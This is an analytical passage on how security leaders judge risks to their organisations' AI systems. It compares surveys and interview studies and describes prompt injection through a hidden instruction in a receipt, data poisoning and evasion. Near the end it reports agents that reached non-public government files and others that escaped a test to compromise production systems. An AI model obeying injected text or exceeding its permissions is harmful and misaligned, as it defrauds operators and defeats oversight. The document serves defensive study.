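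| Source | Share | Who answered | What they reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues | 3.6% | 139 machine-learning practitioners | An attack on a machine-learning system that they could describe |
| Pentera | 18% | About 225 large US companies that attackers had compromised | A compromise that affected AI systems |
| IBM | Over 20% | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach that targeted AI models or applications |
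| Bromiley | 42% | Security and IT staff | "Adversarial attacks on AI models", observed or experienced |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Nearly half | Organisations in the survey | A security incident related to an AI agent |
| PointGuard AI, citing the Alliance | 65% | Organisations in the survey | An incident related to an AI agent in the past year |

Most of this spread probably comes from who was surveyed and how the question was worded. An incident "related to an AI agent" needn't involve an attacker. The Alliance's summary of the Zenity survey describes agents exceeding their intended permissions during routine operations, which a company could reasonably call a security incident.

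### Why the counts are too low and too high at once

These statistics include an attack only if somebody notices it, realises that the AI system was the target, and reports it in a survey. Suppose the assistant follows the hidden instruction in the fraudulent receipt. The refund system logs a valid refund from an authorised account. The bank doesn't keep the text that the assistant read, so nobody can find the instruction afterwards, and the finance department writes off $200 as a mistaken refund. When a research firm asks the CISO whether anyone has attacked the bank's AI, she answers no in good faith.

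Many organisations would be in the same position. In a BCG survey, only 23 per cent of companies had applied monitoring or logging to their AI agents, and fewer than 20 per cent had any detection for prompt injection. Employees who use AI tools through private accounts leave even fewer records. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's finding that 67 per cent of users reach AI services from their work devices through non-corporate accounts. Even a company that logs everything on its own network could miss an attack like ShadowLeak, which ran on the provider's servers.

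Surveys can greatly undercount attacks that companies fail to detect. If 100 companies had all suffered a prompt injection, but only the 23 with agent logs could discover it and only half of those looked in the right place, about 12 would report an attack.

False alarms raise the reported rate, and they distort it most when real attacks are rare. Suppose attackers have hit 2 companies in every 100, and both noticed. If a tenth of the other 98 also answer yes, because the question was loose or because they never explained an odd incident, the survey will report nearly 12 per cent, and five out of six of those reports will be wrong. This worry is realistic, since 19 of the 24 people who said yes in the study by Grosse and colleagues did not go on to describe an attack on machine learning. The researchers also asked participants about an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data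 deletes the model after training. On average, participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said it concerned them a great deal. A survey with only tick-box answers cannot detect either problem.

Vendors have a reason to leave the questions loose, because a large number helps sell the product. Some of the inflation happens later, when somebody turns the results into a headline. In the SANS survey, 45 per cent of practitioners reported a confirmed AI-enabled attack and 33 per cent a suspected one. Bromiley adds the two figures and tells leaders that adversarial AI is "already inside 78% of organizations", without saying that some of the attacks were only suspected. Both figures also refer to attackers' use of AI, not to attacks on the organisation's own models.

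News coverage can add to the distortion. Verizon's yearly breach report found that 31 per cent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, put that number under a headline about AI-assisted attacks in 31 per cent of breaches. Verizon's press release says only that AI is speeding up the exploitation of known flaws. The Hacker News ran an article on the Pentera survey that opens by claiming most security leaders are struggling to defend AI with unfit tools and skills. A note at the end discloses that a Pentera director wrote it. The article leaves out the finding that 55 per cent of the executives consider their AI systems at least as well protected as the rest of their IT.

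Nobody has measured how strong either bias is, so there is no reason to think they cancel out. Attacks on AI systems happen, and companies that have suffered a breach report them fairly often, but the bank's CISO can't work out from the published numbers how likely an attack on her assistant is this year. The numbers are also slightly out of date for any organisation that has just started using agents, because IBM's cases end in February 2026 and Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers October 2024 to November 2025.

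### Simple attacks and familiar ones

If real attackers mostly use stolen keys and trial and error, a CISO who concentrates on keys and ordinary fraud controls may be judging the risk quite well. Academic attacks on models, by contrast, often use gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would move the model's output. The attacker then makes the changes that move it furthest. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues titled a 2022 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and Evtimov and colleagues had already said much the same about the deployed systems they examined.

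The few documented cases fit this view. The job applicants in the study by Grosse and colleagues needed only patience. Another participant had watched users evade a spam filter by trying different comments and telling each other which ones got through. Ordinary users can carry out this kind of evasion without knowing the mathematics of machine learning.

IBM's data point the same way. The most common causes of AI breaches were compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and misconfigured cloud services, at 27 per cent each. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92 per cent of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure means little without a baseline, and the baseline is high, since only 40 per cent of all organisations in the study reported access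 controls on their AI models and data, leaving 60 per cent without them.

The two percentages allow a rough calculation. Of 600 organisations, about 120 had an AI breach, and about 110 of those lacked access controls. About 360 of the 600 lacked them. The rate of AI breaches would then be 31 per cent (110 of 360) for organisations without access controls and 4 per cent (10 of 240) for organisations with them. The real difference is likely to be smaller, because IBM's two questions may not have used the same definition, and a company that has just lost data is unlikely to describe its controls as proper. But the comparison suggests that access controls, a familiar measure, would have prevented many of these breaches.

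Verizon's data shows that criminals who use AI mostly stick to known methods. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques in that data were rare or novel. Verizon's researchers, quoted in Insurance Journal (2026), conclude that AI so far scales up "techniques defenders already know how to detect", but add that this judgement might be obsolete by the time anyone reads it. Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), discusses AI as a tool for attackers and as a way employees leak data. It gives no figure for attacks on companies' own AI systems, so Verizon's result can't settle how common those attacks are.

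One weakness of this argument is that a simple attack may still be unfamiliar. Hiding a sentence in a receipt is at least as simple as stealing an engineer's key, but the bank has far better controls against the theft. In IBM's study, the two most expensive kinds of AI incident were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. The average breach of any kind cost $4.99 million. The two AI averages come from subsets of roughly 120 organisations, so the exact amounts aren't very reliable. Still, some attackers evidently got in through text they fed to the model. The evidence on simple means supports fixing access controls first, but it doesn't show that little risk would remain afterwards.

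### Do leaders know about the risk?

By 2026 nearly all security leaders recognised the risk, at least in general terms. Pentera asked the 300 executives in its survey what they would tell their chief executive about their confidence in defending their AI systems. About 78 per cent chose "somewhat confident", an answer that also acknowledged gaps, 21 per cent said they were behind where they should be, and only 1 per cent called themselves well prepared. In the 2026 AI Pulse Poll by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, 45 per cent of respondents called AI risks an urgent priority. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, cites a World Economic Forum finding that 87 per cent of executives saw AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. CyberEdge Group (2026) surveyed 1,200 security professionals in 17 countries, who judged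 companies' proprietary language models the hardest thing to secure. Even the Pentera director writing in The Hacker News, who had a commercial incentive to portray executives as unaware, said the gaps do not come from "a lack of awareness or intent".

It is less clear what they are aware of. Georgia CEO's *EY Study* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 96 per cent of 500 senior security leaders called AI-enabled attacks, meaning attacks by people who use AI, a significant threat. ISACA's respondents picked out the dangers of misinformation, privacy violations, social engineering (tricking people into helping the attacker) and the loss of intellectual property. A CISO could worry about everything on that list without ever having considered that a gang might copy her fraud model by making small card payments. Concern about AI in general is therefore poor evidence that a leader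 understands attacks on AI systems.

Leaders also often don't know which AI systems their organisations run. In Pentera's survey, 66 per cent said they had limited visibility, and 33 per cent said their visibility was good but staff were probably using tools without permission. None claimed to see everything. Among the practitioners in the SANS survey, 63 per cent named lack of visibility as a governance challenge, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. The leaders report this gap themselves, so it doesn't make them complacent, but any estimate of their exposure leaves out systems they haven't found.

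### How high do they rank it?

Pentera also asked the executives to name the three parts of their systems that worried them most. Staff accounts and access rights, cloud systems, web-facing systems and APIs were each named by about half of them. No more than about a fifth named AI systems. On its own, this result makes it look as if the executives are neglecting AI risk.

The ranking looks sensible given the same executives' experience of attacks. When attackers broke in, they affected web-facing systems in more than 60 per cent of cases, accounts and access rights in 53 per cent, and AI systems in 18 per cent. A leader who ranks AI below passwords is following the pattern of these incidents. That could still be a mistake if most attacks on AI go undetected, or if such attacks are about to become much more common, but either claim would need evidence. Leaders may also have good reasons specific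 to their own organisations. When participants told Grosse and colleagues that poisoning didn't matter to them, the most common explanation was that no outsider could reach their training data, and one pointed out that the company's data came from its own clinical studies.

AI security seems to rank higher in spending plans than in the list of worries. All but one of the 300 executives Pentera surveyed expected the security of AI systems to increase their spending in 2026. Only 1 per cent had a separate budget for it, while 78 per cent paid for it from a broader security budget and 21 per cent expected to create a separate one within a year. According to a press release from the research company ETR, AI security is overtaking cloud security as the top priority for enterprises. A leader can reasonably worry more about passwords today and still put most of her new money into AI, where she has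 done less so far.

SANS gave a separate set of questions to 57 senior security leaders and asked how their priorities had changed over the past year. About 63 per cent had moved towards using AI for defence, and 16 per cent, or nine people, towards protection against AI-enabled threats. These answers don't show whether leaders underestimate the risks to their own AI systems, although Bromiley takes them as a sign that leaders are slow to respond to the danger. The sample is small and, more importantly, SANS offered a choice between using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A CISO who had spent the year securing her own assistant and fraud model would have had no suitable answer, except perhaps "no change". SANS also asked only about changes in priorities, so a leader who already gave a threat plenty of attention would look the same as one who ignored it.

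### Do they believe they are covered?

Of the three possible mistakes, the 2026 data best supports misplaced trust in existing controls, though in a mild form. Leaders don't claim to be safe, but they rely on general-purpose controls, often describe these as equal to what protects the rest of their IT, and have seldom checked how they perform against attacks on AI.

The best evidence on what security leaders rely on comes from *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026). Zeltser and Yu, his partner on the AI Defense Matrix, surveyed more than 300 security professionals that summer. The anonymous survey had ten questions, and Zeltser asked readers to pass it to colleagues responsible for AI security (*Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*). People who respond to such a request are probably more interested in the subject than the average CISO. Zeltser and Yu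 also have a stake in the subject, since they publish both the matrix and a catalogue that maps security products to it.

Respondents most often protected AI with tools and processes they already had. Features built into AI and cloud services came second, controls built in-house third, and products made specifically for AI security last.

Zeltser and Yu also asked which AI assets had at least one dedicated control, meaning one set up specifically for that asset. An asset without one may still have other protection. The three assets that make an agent work were the least likely to have a dedicated control: its connecting software, run-time data and credentials. Respondents most often named run-time data and agent credentials as their main worry. Judging by EchoLeak, they are worrying about the right part of the system, but they haven't yet done much about it. AI-generated code was the most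 widespread asset and almost nobody's main worry, even though fewer than half of the organisations that had it also had a dedicated control for it. Zeltser suggests that respondents either trust their existing code-security tools or haven't thought about the question much.

Unclear responsibility may explain part of the delay. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable. Respondents in the undecided group were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset, though the group was small. In Pentera's survey, 56 per cent called AI security a shared responsibility, and 20 per cent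 assigned it to the security team alone.

Pentera's figures on controls agree with Zeltser's. Three-quarters of the executives used existing tools to protect AI systems, 11 per cent had dedicated tools, and 64 per cent were evaluating some. A third said they had no technical controls for AI. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and since 75 and 33 add up to 108, at least 8 per cent must have said both that existing tools covered their AI and that they had no controls. They may have taken "controls" to mean controls made for AI, or some may have rushed through the online survey, which took about eight minutes.

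Fifty-five per cent said their AI systems had the same level of controls as the rest of their IT, which is the closest any answer comes to a direct claim of being protected. Another 44 per cent said AI was behind. An executive could truthfully report equal controls and still be less protected than she thinks, because the same controls may work less well on an AI assistant than on a payroll system.

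*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 113 CISOs, conducted in April and May 2026 by IANS, which advises security leaders, and Artico Search, which recruits them. CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated theirs at 7.8. This complicates the idea that leaders are too relaxed, because if ignorance were the main problem, the least prepared CISOs should be the least worried.

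The 3.7 risk rating is harder to interpret. It may be low because good programmes have reduced the risk, or because CISOs trust controls that don't work. Each CISO rated her own risk, and the account doesn't describe any outside check. CISOs who were optimistic about the next 24 months were more likely than pessimists to say that senior leadership had a fair or good understanding of AI risk (80 per cent against 48), to control the AI security budget (81 against 50) and to have fully staffed teams (41 against 9). None of these figures measures whether an attack would succeed. Steve Martano of Artico, one of the people behind the survey, observes that most data on AI risk come from vendors and so reflect "the supply side of the equation". The survey's data come from CISOs, who have their own blind spots, and these findings would please the CISOs whom IANS and Artico serve.

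In the SANS survey, half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36 per cent of the practitioners did. The two groups didn't necessarily work for the same organisations, so the 14-point gap need not reflect a real difference in perception, although Bromiley argues that it must because both groups answered the same question. The survey also included only 57 leaders, so even if SANS had drawn both groups at random, the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 28 points. The 50 per cent of leaders who claimed a formal programme and the 44 per cent who claimed to be at an early stage of policy-writing need not overlap either, though Bromiley says that some leaders claimed both. It remains plausible that some programmes exist mainly on paper, and one respondent described the job as to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore".

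Questions about what an organisation can do reveal more than questions about confidence. In ISACA's poll, only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56 per cent didn't know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. ISACA's article on the poll gives no sample size, and it recommends the kind of education that ISACA sells. But somebody who doesn't know how to stop a system can't have a firm idea of how much damage an attack on it would do. At 200,000 messages a day, the bank's assistant would answer more than 8,000 in the first hour of a delay.

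Few organisations seem to have tested their defences by attacking their own AI systems. An earlier study by IANS and Artico found that 29 per cent had done this, although 74 per cent of AI environments took in data from outside sources. Pentera's figures are higher, but they vary widely with the question. About 52 per cent of the executives it surveyed had their testers target AI systems, while 96 per cent said their testing covered some AI-related scenario, which Pentera defines to include phishing emails written by AI. A bank that had only sent its staff such emails would count among the 96 per cent, but its CISO still wouldn't know whether the bank's AI assistant obeys instructions in a receipt.

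## Why do defenders assume that existing controls are enough?

Suppose the bank's CISO believes that the email filter would stop a receipt with hidden instructions. She might never have heard of the attack, or she might know about it but reason as if the assistant were ordinary software. Her analysts might have told her, truthfully, that they have never found such a receipt. She might assume that the data scientists handle the problem while they assume that she does. She might have had a different problem in mind when she said the assistant was secure, or have sensibly decided to deal with stolen passwords first. The remedy depends on which of these is true. A training course does little for a bank where everyone understands the attack but nobody is responsible for preventing it.

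Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people about this for several years. The early studies mostly questioned developers of machine-learning models, not CISOs, and all of them predate assistants that read email and issue refunds. They are a good record of how people reasoned about attacks on models, but they can't show how common that reasoning is among security leaders today.

### Microsoft's interviews at 28 organisations

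Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, the early study that comes closest to covering blue teams. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were the same person in some smaller organisations. Ten of the 28 organisations were in cybersecurity and about 12 more were in fields such as healthcare, banking and government, so this group should have been better prepared than most.

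All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named spearphishing (fraudulent email tailored to a particular victim) and malware as the top threats, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Only five claimed a working knowledge of the subject.

Kumar and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten organisations in their study lacked the right tools to secure their models. The figure is 25 of 28 in the introduction but 22 of 25 in the findings, which exclude three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction probably counts those three as lacking tools, since 22 and 3 make 25, but the researchers don't explain the difference. The figure of 22 of 25 is safer because it covers only organisations that answered.

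These organisations admitted the gap and asked for guidance, but their trust in their suppliers was misplaced. Many of the analysts expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software libraries for building models, to be secure against manipulation already. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people used to traditional software assume a library from Google or Facebook has been through rigorous security testing.

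That assumption is fair for ordinary flaws, because users of a popular library report its bugs and maintainers fix them. But the library supplies only the training procedure. The bank's fraud model also depends on the bank's payment records, which PyTorch's developers never see. If a thief's payments are in those records, a model trained with a flawless copy of PyTorch will still learn to accept the thief's spending pattern.

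Others left security to their cloud provider. Ten of the 28 organisations used machine learning as a hosted service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Another 16 built their models with existing libraries, so 26 of the 28 could rely on a supplier in this way. When the researchers asked which single attack would hurt most, ten respondents chose poisoning, the most common answer, and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on the software a model depends on. Each respondent had only one vote, so some may also have worried about suppliers.

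The provider of the bank's assistant works to make the model resist injected instructions, so defenders may make the same assumption about the assistant. However, the provider doesn't know the bank's refund rules, so the bank has to enforce them itself.

### Ordinary security reasoning, applied to models

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to draw their machine-learning system and mark where an attacker could strike. They date the interviews to 2019, which is probably a mistake because they also report holding them online due to the COVID-19 pandemic. Two multinational companies refused to take part after assessing the risk.

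Several participants began by discussing an attack on a model but ended up describing an ordinary break-in. One moved from evasion to who knew the company's keys. Another thought that an attacker would have to log in to the company's computers to perform membership inference, although the attacker only needs to see the model's answers. A third associated the word "backdoor" with a malicious software package. A fourth said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although users could upload the data themselves.

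In all four cases, the participant imagined an attack through a route that a familiar control already protects. This helps explain how a person can know the word "poisoning" and still expect passwords to prevent it. Similarly, one participant in a survey by Grosse and colleagues considered evasion irrelevant because the organisation had multi-factor login, role-based access, logging and encryption. These are good controls, but a thief who wants to evade a bank's fraud model never logs in. He pays with a stolen card, and the bank's own payment system sends the transaction to the model.

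Explaining the attacks does not always correct this misunderstanding. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, and towards the end they defined attacks on models and gave examples. Some participants formed wrong ideas about the attacks while listening, and only a detailed discussion corrected them. One worked for a company that let customers query its models over the internet, so any customer could have tried to fool the models with altered inputs. This participant thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems.

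Nine of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues believed they had techniques in place that worked as defences. The researchers didn't test these defences, so some participants may have been right. A few had protection that they hadn't thought of as security. Three, for example, had people checking part of the process for other reasons, which can make poisoning harder. If the bank has staff who review disputed payments before the fraud model is trained on them, it is in a similar position. It would be a mistake to replace those reviewers with software on the grounds that they have nothing to do with security.

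### How much is plain ignorance?

Many developers in the early studies didn't know about the attacks. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 online survey of 83 practitioners. The survey described four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 24 per cent of participants had heard of none of them. The true share may have been higher, because the invitation mentioned security and probably attracted people interested in it.

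About 65 per cent of participants called securing their models important or very important. The researchers also scored each participant's awareness, based on familiarity with attacks and defences, and compared it with how important the participant thought security was. The correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so participants who cared about security were hardly more likely to know what could go wrong. The same may be true of the leaders who called AI risk urgent in the 2026 surveys. Years of experience with machine learning had the strongest relationship with awareness, at 0.36, and level of education had no clear effect.

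Knowledge of adversarial machine learning seems to make people more concerned about attacks, but not necessarily more likely to expect one. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, participants who reported having this knowledge rated individual attacks as more relevant to them. Their knowledge was also statistically related to the number of protective measures their organisation had, but not significantly related to how likely they thought an attack was in the next year.

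*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on what defenders know. It reports interviews conducted between January 2025 and April 2026 with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who test defences by attacking them), two SOC managers and four CISOs. The interviews were about using language models in the SOC itself, for tasks such as summarising threat reports and sorting alerts.

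The researchers presented each participant with five risks, among them made-up answers, data leakage and relying too much on the model. They left out prompt injection and poisoning to focus on the consequences of using language models, not techniques for attacking them. Participants kept raising both anyway. One analyst said that no reliable defence against prompt injection exists yet. A security engineer considered the risk high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. One red teamer wanted "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks", which suggests that they considered the existing playbooks inadequate.

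This conflicts with the idea that blue teams have never heard of these attacks, but it doesn't show what the average analyst knows. The researchers accepted only people with experience of language models and turned away three applicants who had none. Participants had also spent much of a nearly 80-minute interview discussing what could go wrong with language models, which made prompt injection easy to think of. They were discussing the SOC's own tools, and an analyst who worries about a model that reads security logs may never have considered risks to the customer-service assistant, let alone whether a gang could copy the fraud model.

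The study also shows that informed people don't always protect themselves. Many participants felt strong pressure from competitors to adopt language models despite their concerns. They often recommended safeguards that they didn't use. For example, nearly all of them mentioned having the model look up trusted documents before answering, but only one reported doing it. That safeguard is mainly meant to prevent made-up answers, so we can infer little from this example about defences against prompt injection. Still, if people know about a problem and can name a remedy but haven't applied it, something other than ignorance must be holding them back.

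### No logs, no incidents, no budget

Defenders who lack evidence of attacks on AI systems may not fund the logging that would provide it. Suppose a bank doesn't log what its AI assistant reads, so refunds triggered by fraudulent receipts look like ordinary mistakes. At the end of the year, the CISO counts 30 stolen passwords, four malware infections and no incidents involving the assistant. She turns down an engineer's request for $60,000 to log what the assistant reads because she has no incident to justify it, and she spends the money on password security. The next year, twice as many fraudulent receipts succeed, but she still counts no incidents involving the assistant.

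The CISO is sensible to fund the problems her team finds, but she is wrong to treat zero detected attacks as strong evidence that none succeeded. Imagine 100 banks like hers, and suppose criminals have successfully attacked the assistants of 50 of them. If every bank's logs and detection rules caught 80 per cent of such attacks, 10 of the attacked banks would find nothing, as would the 50 that were not attacked. A bank that found nothing would then have a 10 in 60 chance, or about 17 per cent, of having been attacked. If the banks had almost no logs and caught only 2 per cent, 49 of the attacked banks would find nothing, and the chance would be 49 in 99, barely below the original 50 per cent.

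The early interviews show most of this loop. None of the 21 practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy or compared this month's data with last month's, which might reveal poisoning that did obvious damage. One waited for clients to complain. If the bank's fraud model wrongly passed a few dozen stolen-card payments, these methods would probably not reveal it. Kumar and colleagues called machine-learning systems "illegible" to security analysts because analysts could not see how the systems operated.

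One participant in the study by Bieringer and colleagues worked on computer vision at a company whose users could upload images. This person accepted that some users might try to get around the system but wasn't really concerned about poisoning, because the company had "not observed that much yet". Another participant, who worked in cybersecurity, relied on monitoring and vigilance and had seen many cases of criminals exploiting gaps in AI systems for fraud. Two people are too few to tell whether the second found attacks because he or she was looking for them or because the cybersecurity company attracted more criminals.

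The survey by Grosse and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. Organisations whose AI systems had already been circumvented differed significantly from the others in how many protective measures they had. An incident may persuade an organisation to spend money on protection, or an organisation with more protection may notice more incidents. The loop involves both effects, and a survey taken at a single moment can't show which came first.

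The bank can also get out of the loop without relying on its logs. A customer may complain that a refund never arrived, or an outside researcher may report a flaw, as happened with EchoLeak. A strict version of the loop also can't explain why most executives in Pentera's survey expected to spend more on AI security even though they had not reported an attack on their AI systems.

The loop explains why a low estimate of the risk persists, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is wrong, because a bank that nobody had attacked would see the same loop.

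### Each team relies on another

Mink and colleagues looked for obstacles other than missing knowledge and found many in how companies divide work. Participants often couldn't name anyone responsible for protecting the models. Some did a little of the work themselves out of a sense of duty. Others assigned it to the security team, the web developers or the company's owner.

A data scientist and manager in banking, interviewed by Mink and colleagues, thought existing security was enough to deal with attacks on models. "I think we are covered," the participant said, seeing the security team as the first line of defence. But the participant also said that their own team and the security team had never worked on a project together. Clients could query the bank's models and see the answers, which is all the access an attacker needs to start extracting information from them. Mink and colleagues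 didn't interview the security team, so it is unclear whether that team knew about the models.

Together with the Microsoft interviews, this suggests how a whole organisation can come to believe in a control that doesn't exist, even if everyone does their own job well. The data scientists rely on the security team, the security analysts rely on the makers of the software library or the cloud provider, and the provider knows nothing about the organisation's refunds or payment limits.

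The teams that build a model can be just as isolated from one another. One data engineer knew little about what would happen to the data they supplied, and some data scientists didn't know how the data had been collected. Several participants trusted data because it came from inside the company or from a client, though they didn't know how it had been protected. Poisoning can exploit these gaps in knowledge. At the bank, the criminals' innocent-looking payments enter through the payments team, and the damage appears months later in the data scientists' model.

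Even someone clearly responsible for security may have other priorities. Participants described short deadlines that left no time for security, and one said that proper protection would require "three or four very expensive individuals". Others objected to defences that made a model less accurate. Knowledge alone would not have removed these obstacles, though the sample can't show how common they are. Mink and colleagues also recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, who may see less of how a company divides responsibility than its permanent staff do.

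### "AI security" can mean something else

Some of defenders' apparent overconfidence may come from how the question was asked. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to name the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI before describing any particular attack to them. They sorted the answers by topic, and an answer could cover several topics. Attacks on models came up 21 times, ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times, and concerns about data 52 times. Many of the data answers, such as "data security", were too vague to classify further.

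In the more recent interviews with SOC practitioners, nearly all participants thought they could easily reduce the risk of data leakage by running the language model on their own servers. That is a reasonable way to reduce leakage, because the text no longer goes to an outside provider. Suppose the bank moves its assistant onto its own servers and the CISO tells the board that she has dealt with AI security. She may be right about customer data, but a receipt with hidden instructions would work just as well as before. As one of the red teamers noted, a model on an organisation's own server "is still a target for attackers".

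Bieringer and colleagues found that their participants were thinking about the right attack but misunderstood how it worked. The CISO in this example, by contrast, understands leakage and has chosen a suitable control for it, but nobody has asked her about prompt injection.

### Perhaps passwords should come first

The analyst who called adversarial machine learning futuristic in 2020 was probably right about the year ahead, since spearphishing was a daily problem and documented attacks on models were rare. In the study by Bieringer and colleagues, seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models. One worked on a medical system and couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling it. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that this lack of concern may have reflected an actual lack of harmful attacks.

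Costs can justify a low ranking too. Suppose the fraud model saves the bank $20 million a year, and a defence against evasion makes it slightly less accurate, which cuts those savings by 2 per cent, or $400,000 a year. If the CISO thinks that a serious attack has a one-in-ten chance each year and that the defence would stop half of such attacks, the defence is worth adopting only if an attack would cost more than $8 million. If her estimates are reasonable, a CISO who declines the defence on this basis hasn't underestimated the risk.

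But this explains a decision to spend little, not a belief that existing controls work. A CISO who has ranked the risk rationally would say that an attack might well succeed and that she has chosen to accept it. The banking manager, by contrast, felt covered. We can also check the reasons people give. If outsiders can't reach a company's training data, it has a good reason to worry less about poisoning. But encryption is a poor reason for any company to worry less about evasion, because the attacker uses the system in the normal way.

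### What would tell the explanations apart?

Several of these explanations may be true of the same organisation, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People don't know about the attack | Explaining it leads to new controls | Informed teams have no more controls than others |
| They reason as they would about ordinary software | They can name the attack but cite logins, encryption or a trusted library as the defence | They correctly predict which controls a test attack will get past |
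| Missing evidence keeps the estimate low | New logs reveal real attacks, and money follows | The logs catch planted attacks but find no real ones |
| Nobody owns the problem | Each team names another team when asked who would stop the attack | Appointing an owner changes nothing |
| "AI security" is ambiguous | Confidence falls when the question describes a particular attack | Confidence is the same under both wordings |
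| Leaders have ranked the risk sensibly | They expect a test attack to succeed and can explain why they accept the risk | The result of the test surprises them |

In Zeltser's survey, organisations that had not decided who was accountable also tended to be missing controls. This is only weak evidence that ownership matters, because an organisation that pays little attention to AI might neglect both. A better test would follow organisations before and after they appoint an owner.

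The most informative observation would compare defenders' predictions with the results of an attack. Interviews record what people say about their defences, and none of the studies described here tested those beliefs by attacking the participants' systems. The bank could do this with 20 harmless test receipts. Before the test, the CISO, the SOC manager and the head of data science would each write down separately how many receipts would get past the controls, which control would stop the rest, and who would notice.

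Suppose 14 get through. If the CISO predicted about that many and could explain why she tolerated it, she had ranked the risk rather than overlooked it. If she predicted none because of the email filter, she misunderstood the attack. If her prediction was accurate but each of the three named a different team as the one that would notice, the bank has not made clear who is responsible for noticing. If the result surprises all three and the bank still has the same controls six months later, the more likely causes are money or divided responsibility, because by then they all know about the attack.

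## What persuades a CISO to act?

If 14 of the bank's 20 test receipts get through, the CISO learns something about her own assistant that she could not have learned from a survey. She then has to decide how much to spend, and often has to justify the amount to a board. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 CISOs by the security vendor Trellix, in which 74 per cent said their board did not clearly understand the risk of insider incidents. Most of the CISOs include AI agents in that category. Evidence that persuades a CISO is therefore more useful if she can also present it to her board.

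### A test on the bank's own system

In an authorised test, a system's owners agree in writing to an attack that uses a harmless payload and that somebody is ready to stop. Each of the bank's test receipts might contain an instruction for the assistant to refund one cent to a card the bank controls. The testers would need permission from the team that runs the refund system, and probably from the model's outside provider.

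After watching a test in which refunds went out despite the email filter, a CISO may still doubt that criminals will target her bank, but she can't keep trusting the filter. This doesn't establish how many CISOs change their spending after such a test.

Fourteen successes show that the attack works, but not how often anyone will try it. Even if every attack in the test fails, the system may still be vulnerable. If one malicious receipt in ten would succeed, all 20 test receipts would still fail about one time in eight, and a gang that sent 1,000 could expect 100 refunds. The test also covers only the tricks that the testers thought of, and its results go out of date when the provider changes the model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards organisation, recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and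 test its security again. It also recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to the system.

Independence matters because a vendor offering a free test would like a dramatic result. The CISO should ask how many messages the vendor tried, see the ones that worked, and find out whether one of the bank's existing settings would have stopped them.

### Another organisation's incident

Pogorelec describes two incidents from mid-2026 that a CISO can't dismiss as laboratory exercises and that a board will remember. In June, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. In July, AI agents running with reduced safeguards broke out of a controlled test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

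The CISO can reasonably object that these two incidents don't resemble her problem. In both, agents went beyond what their operators intended, whereas she worries about a stranger hiding an instruction in a receipt. EchoLeak is much closer to the bank's assistant, but it has no known victims. Publicity is also a poor guide to how often incidents happen, since a single strange one can get more coverage than a thousand stolen passwords.

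The bank can learn more from an incident elsewhere by checking whether one step of it would work on its own systems. After the Medicare case, for example, it could check whether the assistant's account can open anything besides the help pages and the refund system. An engineer could probably find out in an afternoon, and the bank would then have evidence about its own systems.

### A benchmark against peers

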